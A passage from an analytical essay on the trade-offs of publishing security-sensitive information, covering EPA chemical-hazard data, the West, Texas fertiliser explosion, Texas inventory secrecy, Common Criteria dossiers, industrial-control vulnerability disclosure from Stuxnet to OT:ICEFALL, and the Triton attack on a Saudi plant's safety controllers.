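Neither agency tried to estimate how many lives disclosure would save or how many deaths it would cause, and either number could be larger. If publicity prevented a tenth of the accidental deaths EPA counted, it would save about two lives every three years. Publication would cancel that benefit if it raised the annual probability of an attack that killed 1,000 people by about 1 in 1,500. No one can measure so small a change in the probability of terrorism, so the officials had to rely on judgement.

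EPA found that skilled people could estimate the consequences from public data fairly easily, but that ordinary residents were unlikely to try. Withholding the official document might therefore hinder a plant's neighbours more than a capable terrorist group. The Department of Justice stressed how much effort these calculations would take, especially for thousands of plants. That is a stronger argument against publishing a searchable national database than against giving residents the file on one plant.

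Even small obstacles discourage readers. EPA estimated that local committees received only about 3,500 requests a year for chemical information, though about 560,000 sites had to report to them. A website that ranked polluters and explained the health effects of their emissions drew more than 500,000 page views a month. EPA also found that many officials were afraid to obtain or pass on the consequence data, although the 1999 law punished only wilful disclosure. In *Internet, EPA and Terrorism?*, Logomasini complained instead that the final rule was so weak that the data might well end up online anyway.

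Withholding the data did not physically protect the plants. The Congressional Research Service (2003) found that many plants might lack adequate safeguards and that EPA's authority to regulate against terrorism was unclear. The Department of Homeland Security began enforcing chemical security standards in 2007. Congress let that programme lapse in July 2023, but the restrictions on who could read the data remained.

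### West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser store in the town of West, Texas, heated the ammonium nitrate inside, and about thirty tons exploded, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016). The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260. The board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) lists the dead as 12 emergency responders and three members of the public.

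Lead investigator Johnnie Banks said that training and reference materials had not adequately warned responders that the fertiliser could detonate in a fire (Occupational Health & Safety, *West Report Calls for OSHA, EPA Regulatory Changes*, 2016). The county planning committee had no emergency plan for the site. KXXV's *Final Report on West Fertilizer Explosion Released* reported that volunteer fire departments such as West's had not received the lessons of earlier fertiliser fires. One of those fires forced a large evacuation in Bryan, Texas, in 2009.

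Residents did not know of the explosion hazard either, and as the town grew, people built homes and other buildings closer to the fertiliser store. The Synergist (2016), a magazine for workplace health specialists, reported the board's finding that 83% of the 1,300 American sites storing this fertiliser stood within a quarter of a mile of a home. Insurers had inspected the building in West, but the student newspaper Baylor Lariat reported that several of them had not focused on the ammonium nitrate.

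Counter-terrorism secrecy did not cause this ignorance. Specialists had known for decades that ammonium nitrate could explode, and had published accounts of earlier disasters. Putting every page of EPA's worst-case programme online would not have warned the town, because ammonium nitrate was not on the programme's list of chemicals. The company's risk management plan covered its ammonia tanks. The case supports the residents' demand for information, but it also shows that publishing a document helps little if it omits the main hazard or no one brings it to the fire station.

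In May 2016 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that someone had set the fire at West deliberately. It reached this conclusion by ruling out accidental causes, a method that other fire investigators have criticised. If the bureau was right, the fire was a crime as well as a safety failure, but the firefighters would have needed the same warning either way.

### When Texas withheld the inventories

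A year after the explosion, Texas made it harder to learn which chemicals a plant stored. Its health department had received a request for one of the inventories that plants file under the 1986 law, and asked the attorney general, Greg Abbott, whether to release it. In the Dallas Observer's *You Can Find Out If You Live Near Explosive Chemicals*, a department spokesman said that earlier rulings for other agencies had treated similar information as confidential. On 22 May 2014 Abbott ruled that the public had no right to the inventories, because they could help someone build an explosive weapon, the Texas Observer reported.

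According to News 8's *Hazardous chemical lists no longer public record in Texas*, the department soon cited the ruling when it refused to give reporters the latest inventory of an ammonium nitrate store that had burned in Athens, Texas.

Abbott defended the decision as a "win-win" in CBS News' *Abbott*. He argued that state secrecy could stop terrorists, while residents could ask any plant what it stored and get an answer within ten days. In a Texas Tribune transcript, a reporter asked whether people needed to know where the plants were, and Abbott replied, "You know where they are, if you drive around."

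This arrangement had the same logic as the federal reading rooms, since asking each plant in person takes longer than copying a state list. But it depended on the plants' cooperation, and Environment America's *Texas Policy Makers Address Ammonium Nitrate Storage* reports that scores of them refused when reporters followed Abbott's advice. An attacker could also have driven around and asked, so the ruling mainly protected against someone who wanted a statewide list. The department nevertheless refused to release the report on a single site that had just burned.

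The Texas Attorney General's office normally withheld only the details that revealed where chemicals were, but a 2015 letter extended the secrecy to the rest of a report. The requester had asked for the report by naming the site, so removing the location would have protected nothing, and the office reasoned that releasing the rest would disclose confidential information. By that reasoning, people who ask about a plant next door get less information than people who don't know which plant a document describes.

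The Chemical Safety Board later judged the Texas legislature's safety measures since the explosion "not entirely adequate", according to the Texas Tribune (2016). In January 2017, EPA adopted a rule that would have made plants give residents more information on request, but it withdrew that part in 2019, citing security. A 2024 rule gave people within six miles of a plant a new right to request information and required plants to comply by 2027. That year EPA also put some risk management data, but not the worst-case results, on a public map. In 2025 it took the map down and announced that it would reconsider the rule.

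### A public version of a confidential dossier

Makers of security products have a more systematic way to publish part of a dossier. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which independent laboratories examine products such as smart cards and a national body certifies them. Each maker writes a Security Target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist, assumptions about its surroundings, and the security functions the laboratory will check.

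A full Security Target may reveal design secrets, so the maker can publish a shortened version. The scheme's rules require this version to represent the original accurately and to include whatever a reader needs to understand the product's security properties and the scope of the evaluation. The maker may cut design details and some of the reasoning. The certification body also publishes its own report. A buyer can then see, for example, that the evaluation assumed the product would be kept in a locked room, and reject it if their office has none.

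The format makes a gap in the claims easier to find than a mistake in the evidence. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that certified Infineon chips had been generating weak cryptographic keys for years, and that an attacker could calculate some of the secret keys at a practical cost. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with these chips. The flaw survived certification even though the laboratory had access to confidential design material. The researchers found it by studying the chips' keys, not by reading the public dossier. Outsiders can buy and test a smart card but not a nuclear plant, so a plant's public dossier has to include more information.

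### What each kind of redaction lets an outsider check

The owner of the two generators in the basement has claimed that they fail independently, and an outsider wants to know whether this is true.

Deleting passages leaves the structure of the argument in place. If the owner removes only the floor plan, a reader can still check how the two machines' failure probabilities were multiplied, see that the calculation assumes independence, and ask whether one flood could reach both machines. The document won't answer that question, but if the deletions are visible, the reader can see where information is missing and ask about it. The redacted risk reports that some AI developers publish usually take this form too. The method fails when the argument rests entirely on the deleted detail, or when the remaining text still identifies the site.

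If the owner publishes the claims without the evidence, readers learn that the plant should lose all power only once in 25,000 years. They can compare this figure with the record of similar plants. They can also notice if the owner has forgotten a hazard, as an informed reader in West might have noticed that the public plan dealt only with ammonia. But they cannot tell from the figure whether the generators are a mile apart or side by side.

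A public summary is easier to read, and EPA's experience with pollution data suggests that more people will use it. But its author can leave out whatever is embarrassing. EPA and the Department of Justice found that some companies put all their worst-case results in the summaries of their risk management plans, while others included few or none, so readers could not compare plants. The rules for public Security Targets reduce this problem by specifying what a summary must contain. They do not help a reader of the generator summary if its author honestly believed that the two machines were independent.

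An independent reviewer with full access can check the parts removed from the public documents. British inspectors found the weakness in the EPR's control systems this way, and described it publicly in enough detail for other engineers to understand the objection. But the public has to trust the reviewer, who may be careless or depend on the owner for work. The safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod had passed such a review before the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had approved the work without reading the reports properly.

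A count of unresolved hazards would have shown how incomplete the Nimrod safety case was without telling an attacker how to damage the aircraft. Reviewers can publish such counts, along with the questions they asked and whether the owner answered them. They can also say what they inspected themselves and what they accepted on the owner's word. If they find that one flood would disable both generators, they may have to wait until the owner has moved one before announcing the problem, as someone who finds a software flaw waits for a fix.

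## Industrial control systems after Stuxnet

A programmable logic controller is a rugged computer that runs a machine or an industrial process. It reads sensors, runs a stored program many times a second, and switches motors and valves accordingly. For example, controllers set the speed of turbines and open the gates of dams (The Kurzweil Library, *After delay, hacker to show flaws in Siemens industrial gear*, 2011). Operators supervise the controllers from ordinary computers using SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software.

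Few plant owners can install a fix soon after the manufacturer releases it. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers, manufacturers and officials argued, often angrily, about what to publish about vulnerabilities that would stay unpatched for years.

### Why plants patch slowly

Many plants run continuously and stop only for planned maintenance. Robert M. Lee, co-founder of the industrial security firm Dragos, wrote that owners may need two to three years or more to get and apply a patch. He blamed operating constraints rather than ignorance or indifference. If a plant stops once every two years, the chance that a stop begins within any given 45 days is about 6%. Engineers must also test the patched system before restarting, because a delayed command can upset a dangerous process.

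Replacing the controller is harder still. Eric Byres of the firewall maker Tofino Security had designed control systems. In *Address SCADA Security Vulnerabilities NOW, Not Later (plus CoDeSys White Paper)*, he recalled that a project using a $10,000 processor typically needed another $100,000 to $300,000 of design and commissioning. Replacement could also mean weeks of downtime, and he thought a project with only security benefits might never win approval.

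Many controllers, by design, obey any correctly formed command that reaches them over the network, without checking who sent it. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, explained in *Siemens SIMATIC PLCs Reported Issues Summary (Update A)* that designers had left security out of many protocols to make equipment work together easily. It warned that adding protection to an installed controller could break its communications and make the plant lose control of the process.

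### Stuxnet and Auriemma

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, discovered a malicious program that spread through Windows computers and was later called Stuxnet. Over the following months the security firm Symantec and Ralph Langner, a German control systems consultant, published analyses showing that Stuxnet searched for particular Siemens controllers. At Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, it changed the speed of centrifuges while showing operators normal readings.

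Microsoft patched the Windows flaws that Stuxnet used, and Siemens gave customers a tool to remove the worm. Stuxnet also used a database password that had been circulating online since 2008. Siemens at first advised customers not to change it, because doing so could disrupt their plants.

The analyses showed other plant owners that an attacker could hijack a controller without any sign of it on the operators' screens. They also worried the Department of Homeland Security, which ran ICS-CERT. In July 2011 two department officials told a House subcommittee that attackers could use the public information about Stuxnet to build variants for other targets.

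Stuxnet also drew researchers who had never worked on industrial software. Help Net Security's *34 SCADA vulnerabilities revealed* reported that one of them, an Italian named Luigi Auriemma, said he did not know SCADA before he began testing it. On 21 March 2011, without warning the makers, he posted 34 vulnerabilities to the Bugtraq mailing list, with code that demonstrated them. Chemical Facility Security News (2011) counted 13 in products from Iconics, 8 from 7-Technologies, 7 from DATAC and 6 from Siemens. "SCADA is a critical field but nobody really cares about it," Auriemma told Goodin (2011), in *Dozens of exploits released for popular SCADA programs*.

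The flaws he found were in the supervisory software, not in the controllers. Experts told WaterWorld that the flaws were not very serious on their own, but that an intruder could use them to get in and look for others (*SCADA vulnerabilities discovered by researcher*, 2011).

ICS-CERT published alerts on all four makers' products in less than 12 hours. The makers took longer, and on 24 March Tofino Security's *The Italian Job* reported that most had still not told their customers anything, though Iconics had posted a notice the night before. ICS-CERT published detailed advice on the Iconics flaws on 18 April, according to its *ICONICS Genesis (32 & 64) Vulnerabilities*.

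ICS-CERT (2011) reported that on 25 March the Russian company GLEG announced it would add the flaws Auriemma had posted to a pack of exploits for a commercial testing tool. Security testers use such packs legitimately, but attackers can use them too. The announcement came more than three weeks before Iconics customers had ICS-CERT's detailed advice.

### A talk withdrawn in May and given in August

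In May 2011 Dillon Beresford of NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, was due to demonstrate vulnerabilities in Siemens controllers at a conference in Dallas. He had shown his slides to Siemens and ICS-CERT beforehand. They asked him to withdraw after Siemens learned that one of its patches could be bypassed, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Siemens Vulnerabilities?* (2011). Beresford agreed, and said in CNET's *SCADA hack talk canceled after U.S., Siemens request* that they had "asked very nicely" and that the decision was his own. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Decide Not To Give SCADA Vulnerability Talk* (2011), the conference organiser supported his decision, citing the danger to human lives.

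This time the loudest objections were to the secrecy. Siemens suggested that ordinary hackers would struggle to repeat Beresford's work because he had done it under "special laboratory conditions". Beresford replied that he had worked in his own apartment. In Schneier on Security's *New Siemens SCADA Vulnerabilities Kept Secret*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier presented the episode as an example of how companies play down unpublished flaws. Dale Peterson (2011), who ran the control system security consultancy Digital Bond, thought the withdrawal had made a modest story famous and won Beresford a much larger audience.

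On 10 June Siemens released a patch that fixed two of the reported problems in one model, the S7-1200. In July ICS-CERT confirmed that some of the others also affected three older product lines. Beresford gave his talk at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 3 August. He demonstrated eight vulnerabilities in the older S7-300, and had given Siemens and ICS-CERT the details more than a month earlier, according to Tofino Security's *Siemens PLC Security Vulnerabilities* (2011). ICS-CERT nevertheless complained that he had released some of his findings without coordination. It knew of no public copy of his attack code.

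His research led to seven ICS-CERT alerts and a summary advisory (ICS-CERT, 2011). Two of the alerts went only to users of a restricted portal, which plant owners could ask to join. For some other flaws, ICS-CERT released advisories on the portal first and published them on the public web only after users had had time to install the update.

The delay of less than three months had produced one partial patch, and ICS-CERT wrote in August that near-term patches for all the problems would not be possible. It also said it did not consider unauthenticated commands a vulnerability in the protocol, because the protocol was not designed to be secure. Langner objected that ICS-CERT was blaming a standard transport protocol for weaknesses in Siemens's own confidential protocol, which no other major maker used. He also pointed out that plants were installing several thousand new controllers every day,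 which would stay in use for ten years or longer. Siemens could design those more securely even if owners could not patch the old ones.

### Project Basecamp

On 19 January 2012, at Digital Bond's S4 conference in Miami Beach, researchers presented the results of Project Basecamp. They had found vulnerabilities in six controllers from General Electric, Rockwell, Schneider, Koyo and Schweitzer. According to ICS-CERT's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, the researchers had not coordinated with the manufacturers or ICS-CERT.

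The team also released attack tools for the GE controller as modules for Metasploit, a free program that lets people run exploits they could not have written themselves. On the same day, Tenable (2012) released plugins that plant owners could use to check their own controllers. The team released more attack tools on 14 February for GE, Rockwell, Schneider and Koyo controllers. In April the project released a module that could carry out a Stuxnet-type attack on Schneider controllers, according to Threatpost's *Project Basecamp Adds Stuxnet-type Attack Module to Metasploit*. Tools for CoDeSys, a software component built into more than 200 controllers, followed in October.

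Dale Peterson's *Project Basecamp* (2012) explains that he hoped anyone in the industry could now show a plant's executives how easily an attacker could take over their equipment, and that the executives would then demand secure controllers and pay for them. Many people assumed that Basecamp's purpose was to shame the makers, but Peterson did not expect shame to change anything. His model was Firesheep, a browser plugin that let anyone in a coffee shop hijack other customers' Facebook accounts. Researchers had described the underlying weakness more than two years earlier, but the websites fixed it only after users complained.

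Peterson's main example was the GE controller. It had a processor from 1987 and an operating system whose maker had stopped supporting it in 1999, yet GE still sold it for critical infrastructure. He wrote that GE, governments and specialists had known about many of its weaknesses for years, and that in September 2010 GE told customers it would not address them. Besides GE, Peterson blamed customers, the government and consultants, including himself, for keeping quiet for ten years.

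Reid Wightman, one of the Basecamp researchers, also blamed ICS-CERT. He wrote that manufacturers paid Homeland Security to test their products and that the department could not publish the results (Wightman 2012). He also criticised ICS-CERT for deciding that weaknesses built in on purpose were not vulnerabilities, although it did call the Basecamp flaws vulnerabilities.

Wightman expected people to misuse the tools and said he lost sleep over it, but he had no doubt that several governments already had similar ones. He had concluded from Stuxnet that an attacker needs to know the plant at least as well as the exploit. He reasoned that amateurs who used the tools in 2012 would lack this knowledge and do little damage, but that serious attackers might acquire it within five or ten years. He therefore preferred a few clumsy attacks early, if they would force makers to improve their controllers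 before more capable attackers were ready.

Wightman was taking this risk on behalf of plant owners who had not agreed to it. Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT questioned Peterson at the conference about publishing before telling the makers, according to Threatpost's *More from Basecamp*. ICS-CERT warned that the tools could let less skilled people attack the GE controllers. Byres accused Peterson of punishing the people he claimed to help, because owners would have to wait years for secure products and then years more for the money to install them. Byres offered owners free detection rules and settings for his company's firewalls, and acknowledged that the company made money from the firewalls.

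At an industry meeting that spring, described in Control System Security's *Project Basecamp* (2012), owners argued that obscurity had some value because equipment can last twenty years and nobody could fit modern protection to it. They wanted makers to fix obvious holes such as built-in passwords, but not to add strong authentication, which they expected to bring delays and extra costs. They thought isolating the control network was enough. Control System Security doubted that obscurity protected them much, because anyone who could reach such a controller could already send it commands. Attacking it therefore took almost no effort, and publishing another flaw could not make it easier. This is true of attackers who know the protocol, but Metasploit modules also help those who don't.

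In Tofino Security's *S4 SCADA Security Symposium Takeaway*, Byres also reported a study by Sean McBride, who had counted 364 public vulnerabilities in industrial control systems since 2001, 215 of them from the past year. Fewer than half had a patch, and ICS-CERT had found that 60% of the patches it saw did not fix the reported flaw. These figures support Peterson's complaint about the makers, but most of the vulnerabilities had not been fixed even though they were public. Byres doubted that more publicity would help, because most customers never heard about the flaws.

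The first reactions to Basecamp seemed to support his view. exida's *How should you react to news of PLC security vulnerabilities?* recounts that Peterson was asking "Where is the outrage?" a week after the conference. Some makers said they would fix certain flaws only in future generations of hardware, according to Krebs on Security (2012).

### A deadline that seldom applied

In 2011 ICS-CERT normally announced a coordinated vulnerability only once there was a patch or some other protection, except in cases of active attack or serious danger to the public. In July 2012 it changed its policy so that it could publish 45 days after first contacting a vendor that did not respond or would not agree to a reasonable schedule, whether or not a fix existed. Dale Peterson's *SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2012) praised this change. He had criticised ICS-CERT for letting vendors choose the date, but agreed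 that it should be free to wait when a vendor was working hard on a fix. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers software in general, is stricter. Under it, the center will publish after 45 days unless there are extenuating circumstances.

ICS-CERT seems to have used its discretion freely. In 2015 it resolved only 27% of its control system cases within 50 days, and 29% were still open after 200 days, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2016). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which took over ICS-CERT's work, tries to publish at the same time as the maker and the finder.

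Makers also became more organised. Siemens and other large companies set up permanent teams to receive reports of flaws and publish advisories. In July 2012 a group of makers issued a common framework for disclosure, which recommended telling customers about an exceptionally dangerous flaw even before a fix existed. Peterson praised OSIsoft and Emerson for disclosing flaws that government assessments had found in their products, though he called such disclosure rare.

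These reforms began before Basecamp, though it may have hastened them. The makers had been working on their framework for some time, and ICS-CERT had already seen a 270% rise in reported vulnerabilities in 2011. Better handling of reports did not mean that the makers redesigned their controllers.

### OT:ICEFALL

In June 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a set of 56 vulnerabilities caused by insecure design. "OT" stands for operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* notes that ten years had passed since Basecamp. By then attackers had also reached a plant's safety controllers, in the Triton attack of 2017.

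The flaws fell into four groups, as Channel Futures' *Forescout Finds Icefall Vulnerabilities in Devices from Honeywell, Ericsson, More* reported:

- insecure protocols for programming the devices;
- weak encryption or faulty authentication;
- insecure updates of the devices' built-in software;
- functions that let an outsider run programs on the device.

Makers had sold many of the products as "secure by design" or obtained security certificates for them, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘Icefall’ vulnerabilities in leading operational technology products open door to hackers* (2022). Forescout later reported three more flaws, some in CoDeSys, the component that Basecamp had attacked in 2012.

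Basecamp had not led to the general replacement of insecure controllers that Peterson wanted, but neither had keeping quiet in the decade before it. Control System Security predicted in 2012 that unauthenticated protocols would take another ten to fifteen years even to begin to decline, which looks reasonable in hindsight.

Unlike Basecamp, Forescout disclosed its findings through CISA's process, according to *OT/ICS Cybersecurity* by WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body. Forescout named nine makers but withheld the name of a tenth, whose case was still in progress, according to snarang's *OT:ICEFALL*. WaterISAC connected the findings to a US government warning from earlier that year about tools that took control of industrial devices through their normal functions, which meant the tools' builders did not need to wait for anyone to publish a flaw.

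### Advisories and attacks in 2025 and 2026

CISA published 508 advisories on industrial control systems in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026). Dragos' *Launched* reports that 25% of the advisories it reviewed for 2025 offered neither a patch nor any other protection, while a Dragos press release gives 26%. McBride found no patch for more than half of the vulnerabilities published by the start of 2012. The situation has probably improved since then, but the figures are not directly comparable, because McBride counted individual vulnerabilities rather than advisories and Dragos also accepted protections other than patches.

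Most published flaws don't seem to lead to attacks. EmberOT found that attackers were confirmed to have used only 29 (1.3%) of the 2,203 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025. Dragos put the share under active exploitation at 4%. It judged that 3% needed immediate action and that 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection. These low figures are more credible because both companies sell security products and could benefit from reporting higher ones.

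These percentages do not measure how much publication contributes to attacks. An attacker who used one of the 29 flaws may have learned of it from an advisory, or may have found it before the advisory came out, in which case the advisory helped only the defenders. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know when each attacker obtained the flaw. Even the number of attacks is uncertain, since many of the controllers that Wightman's team tested kept no record of the team's attacks.

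Attackers seem to be acquiring the knowledge of plants that Wightman expected them to need. Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, summarises Dragos's finding that in 2025 intruders were mapping how plants control their physical processes, rather than just breaking in and waiting. Most of the damage still came from ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware groups that year. These groups can stop production by locking the Windows computers that operators and engineers use, without exploiting a flaw in any controller.

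## The Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017 intruders put malicious code into the controllers that protect a Saudi petrochemical plant from explosions and gas leaks. The code, later called Triton, Trisis or HatMan, caused two shutdowns. Engineers treated the first as an equipment fault, and investigators found the code only after the second. The attack became public in December 2017, but the first shutdown did not become public until January 2019.

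### How a safety instrumented system works

A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a controller, and valves or switches that stop a process when a measurement passes a set limit. It works separately from the ordinary controls. If those controls let the pressure in a vessel rise too high, the safety controller closes the feed valve without waiting for an operator. Engineers choose the limits after analysing the hazards of each process, so two plants with the same controllers will program them differently.

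The Saudi plant used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that each controller has three processors, which run the same program and vote on every decision. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. If all three fail, the controller can put the plant into a safe state, usually by stopping it.

Suppose a plant's ordinary controls let the pressure pass its limit once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000. A dangerous overpressure will then happen about once in 10,000 years. If an intruder quietly disables the safety system, a dangerous overpressure will happen about once in ten years, even if he does nothing else. If he also controls the process, he can raise the pressure whenever he likes.

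ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017) makes the same distinction. A safety controller does not run the process, so disabling it does no damage while the process behaves normally. The danger comes from attacking the safety controller and the process at the same time. Mechanical devices such as relief valves may still work, and Dragos expected these other layers to limit the damage in most cases. But the safety system is often the last automatic device that can act on the whole process, for example by cutting off fuel.

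Many owners weaken the separation between the two systems by connecting the safety controllers to the same network as the ordinary controllers. This saves wiring and lets operators see all the data on one screen, but it also gives an intruder who reaches the ordinary controllers a path to the safety controllers.

### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

The plant was Petro Rabigh, a refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea, founded by the oil company Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical of Japan. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the intruders had entered the plant's office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. Robert M. Lee of Dragos thought they had been there since 2014. Around 29 May 2017 they reached an engineering workstation in the plant's control system.

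A few days later, one Triconex controller shut down part of the complex. Most accounts place the shutdown on a Saturday evening, when few engineers were at work, although Idaho National Laboratory gives the date as 2 June, a Friday. The plant restarted after about a week.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, safety controllers stopped the plant again. The control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to a reconstruction by E&E News. This time the malicious code had reached six controllers. FireEye, the American security company that later investigated, wrote that the controllers had compared the program code in their processors and detected a mismatch, according to CircleID (2017). The FBI later blamed bugs in the malicious code.

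The attackers probably did not intend either shutdown. They seem to have wanted lasting control of the safety system. A check that engineers had built to catch random faults exposed them, though a more careful attacker might have passed it.

Saudi Aramco sent a team that included Julian Gutmanis, an Australian industrial security specialist, who found the attack tools on an engineering workstation. Schneider's technicians at first mistook the code for ordinary plant software, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers*. Gutmanis thought the attack could at worst have caused an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

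### What the June investigation examined

At the S4 conference in January 2019, Gutmanis said the June investigation had included a mechanical and engineering analysis but no search for an attack, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). He said Schneider took logs from the controller, checked its mechanics, studied the data in a laboratory and concluded that the fault was mechanical.

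Schneider gave a different account in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). The company said that the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California, and that no Schneider employee had been on site to review them. The processors' memory cleared when they lost power, so Schneider could test only whether they worked. It found no fault and sent them back. E&E News, however, reported that Schneider specialists had run tests at the plant before taking the unit away.

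The two sides disagree about who was present and whether anyone diagnosed a fault, but in both accounts nobody looked for an intruder. If Schneider's version is right, the result should have worried the plant more than a broken part would have, because the controller had stopped the plant even though the process was running normally and the hardware was sound. That left the program as a possible cause. But ICS-CERT later found that the code's changes to the controller's built-in software apparently lasted only in memory, so unplugging the processors, a reasonable step in looking for a broken part, probably destroyed the evidence of an attack.

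Other people at the plant had other clues. Its antivirus software had flagged a tool for stealing passwords, and someone had been opening remote sessions on the engineering workstations from the office network. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs of the attack that preceded the August shutdown, and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. It estimated that staff could have understood the attack in less than 10 days by following up these signs. The laboratory worked from published reports and already knew what to look for, so its estimate is probably optimistic.

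Engineers looked after the safety controllers, while separate security staff normally dealt with intruders. Phil Neray of the security company CyberX thought the plant had never settled which team was responsible for checking its protections. Someone who had seen both Schneider's test results and the antivirus alerts would have had good reason to inspect the workstation in June.

Telling other plants in June would probably have helped less. No one had yet found malicious code in a safety controller, and investigators knew of no other victim whose experience could have explained the shutdown. An outside expert might still have asked the right question. Because no one did, the attackers had two more months, during which they ran their programs several times.

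### From private warnings to public reports

On 14 August the Saudi financial news service Argaam reported that Petro Rabigh had fixed a "brief outage". Aramco's team urged Petro Rabigh to bring in outside help, and in September it hired FireEye to remove the intruders.

Even the responders did not share everything with one another. Gutmanis said his team gave Schneider its findings but got little back, and that he first heard Schneider's analysis when the company presented it publicly the following January. Schneider replied that the plant had asked it to communicate only with FireEye.

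The plant had good reason to keep its response secret. In mid-August the attackers realised that the defenders had noticed them and began deleting their traces. When the plant began sending login codes by text message, the attackers changed the phone numbers on some accounts to capture the codes. A few weeks later, according to the US indictment as summarised by Dark Reading, one of them broke into a file server to learn how the refinery had responded to the shutdown.

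Dragos obtained a copy of the code in mid-November. It warned its paying customers, then the US Departments of Homeland Security and Energy and the electricity industry's information-sharing body, and told them it would not publish anything until the news had come out some other way. Dragos explained in *TRISIS* that it never wants to be the first to reveal such a threat. Early publicity can cause alarm that plant owners must deal with while they are still preparing, and it shows the attackers what the defenders know. Dragos acknowledged that staying silent deprives other owners of useful lessons. The policy also suits a company that sells private warnings, since its customers heard about Triton a month before the public.

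FireEye published its analysis on 14 December, and Dragos immediately released its own. ICS-CERT published a technical report and advice to plants on 18 December. ICS-CERT knew that Triton's code might contain bugs but described it as if it worked perfectly, because the attackers could have fixed them since.

Schneider presented its findings at S4 on 18 January 2018. According to Security Boulevard's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day Flaw in Schneider Electric Safety Controllers* (2018), the company revealed that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in some older controllers. A month earlier, Dragos had written that the code did not depend on any vulnerability in Schneider's products. Engineers who read only the December reports would therefore have been wrong about whether the attack exploited a flaw in the controllers.

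Schneider got credit for speaking so openly. Andrew Kling, its director of cybersecurity, said in ITPro Today's *Schneider Exec on Why Triton Malware Still Matters* that once the company understood how serious the attack was, it realised that some transparency would be required. ICS-CERT published an advisory on the affected controllers on 17 April, according to WaterISAC's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B) (ICSA-18-107-02)* (2018), and Schneider released a corrected version of the controller in June, about five months after it had announced the flaw. Delaying the announcement would have done little to stop the original attackers, who already had a working exploit, but other attackers did not have one unless they could get the code.

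### The sample escapes

By the time of Schneider's talk, anyone could get the code. FireEye and Dragos had withheld the important files, but someone probably connected with the investigation had uploaded one of them on 29 August 2017 to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. It seems to have attracted little attention there for months. FireEye's December report included a signature for recognising the code. Defenders could use the signature to search their computers, but it also made the file easier to find on VirusTotal.

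On 22 December a Schneider employee uploaded another essential file so that antivirus companies could analyse it. Schneider removed it within 24 hours, after a third party objected, but people had already copied it to other sites, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis has mistakenly been released on the open internet*. By 24 December the original samples and a readable version of the code were on several websites, the German response team CERT@VDE wrote in *TRISIS/TRITON/HATMAN ICS Malware* (2018).

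Three people familiar with the investigation told CyberScoop that the upload had made it easier for advanced groups to build similar weapons, but that an ordinary hacker could not use the code to its full effect. An attacker would still have to break into a plant, reach its safety network and write the code that does the damage. Dragos thought writing that code would require more knowledge of the particular process than an attacker could probably get by spying on the plant's network alone.

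The leak also let people outside the original investigation check its conclusions. Midnight Blue (2018), a security research company, analysed the public sample with the researcher Ali Abbasi and published the results on 16 January. But Schneider could have provided most of the leak's benefit at a lower risk by sending the sample only to selected antivirus companies.

### What other plants needed to know

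The most useful advice was not to leave a Triconex controller's key switch in the "PROGRAM" position. The controller accepts a new program only when this physical switch is in that position, and Petro Rabigh had left it there on the controllers the attackers changed. Schneider had already warned customers against this in its manuals. An engineer can turn a key without waiting for corrected software, so this advice avoided the delays that make patching a plant so slow.

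In December, ICS-CERT and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) repeated other advice from Schneider. Schneider advised plants to put safety controllers on an isolated network, keep the programming workstations off every other network, lock the cabinets, and show operators an alarm whenever a key is in "PROGRAM". ICS-CERT found that code an intruder had already installed would carry out the intruder's commands whatever the key's position, so turning the key back was not enough. Engineers could use the signatures ICS-CERT published to find the attackers' files on a workstation, but could not run them on the controller.

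Most plants received this advice more than four months after the August shutdown. Investigators needed some of that time to understand the code. But Schneider or the US government could have reminded customers about the key and the network much earlier, without naming the victim or describing the attack. The attackers would have learned almost nothing from a reminder, because they had known since mid-August that the plant was aware of the intrusion.

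Plants waited much longer to hear about the June shutdown, which Gutmanis made public only in January 2019. That was about 19 months after the event, well beyond Annex 13's 12-month target for air accident reports. An engineer who had heard about the shutdown, and whose own safety controller then tripped for no apparent reason, would have had reason to save the controller's memory before cutting the power, inspect the workstation and call the security team. He did not need to know how the code worked to do this, and the story would have given an attacker little help.

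### What stayed secret, and for how long

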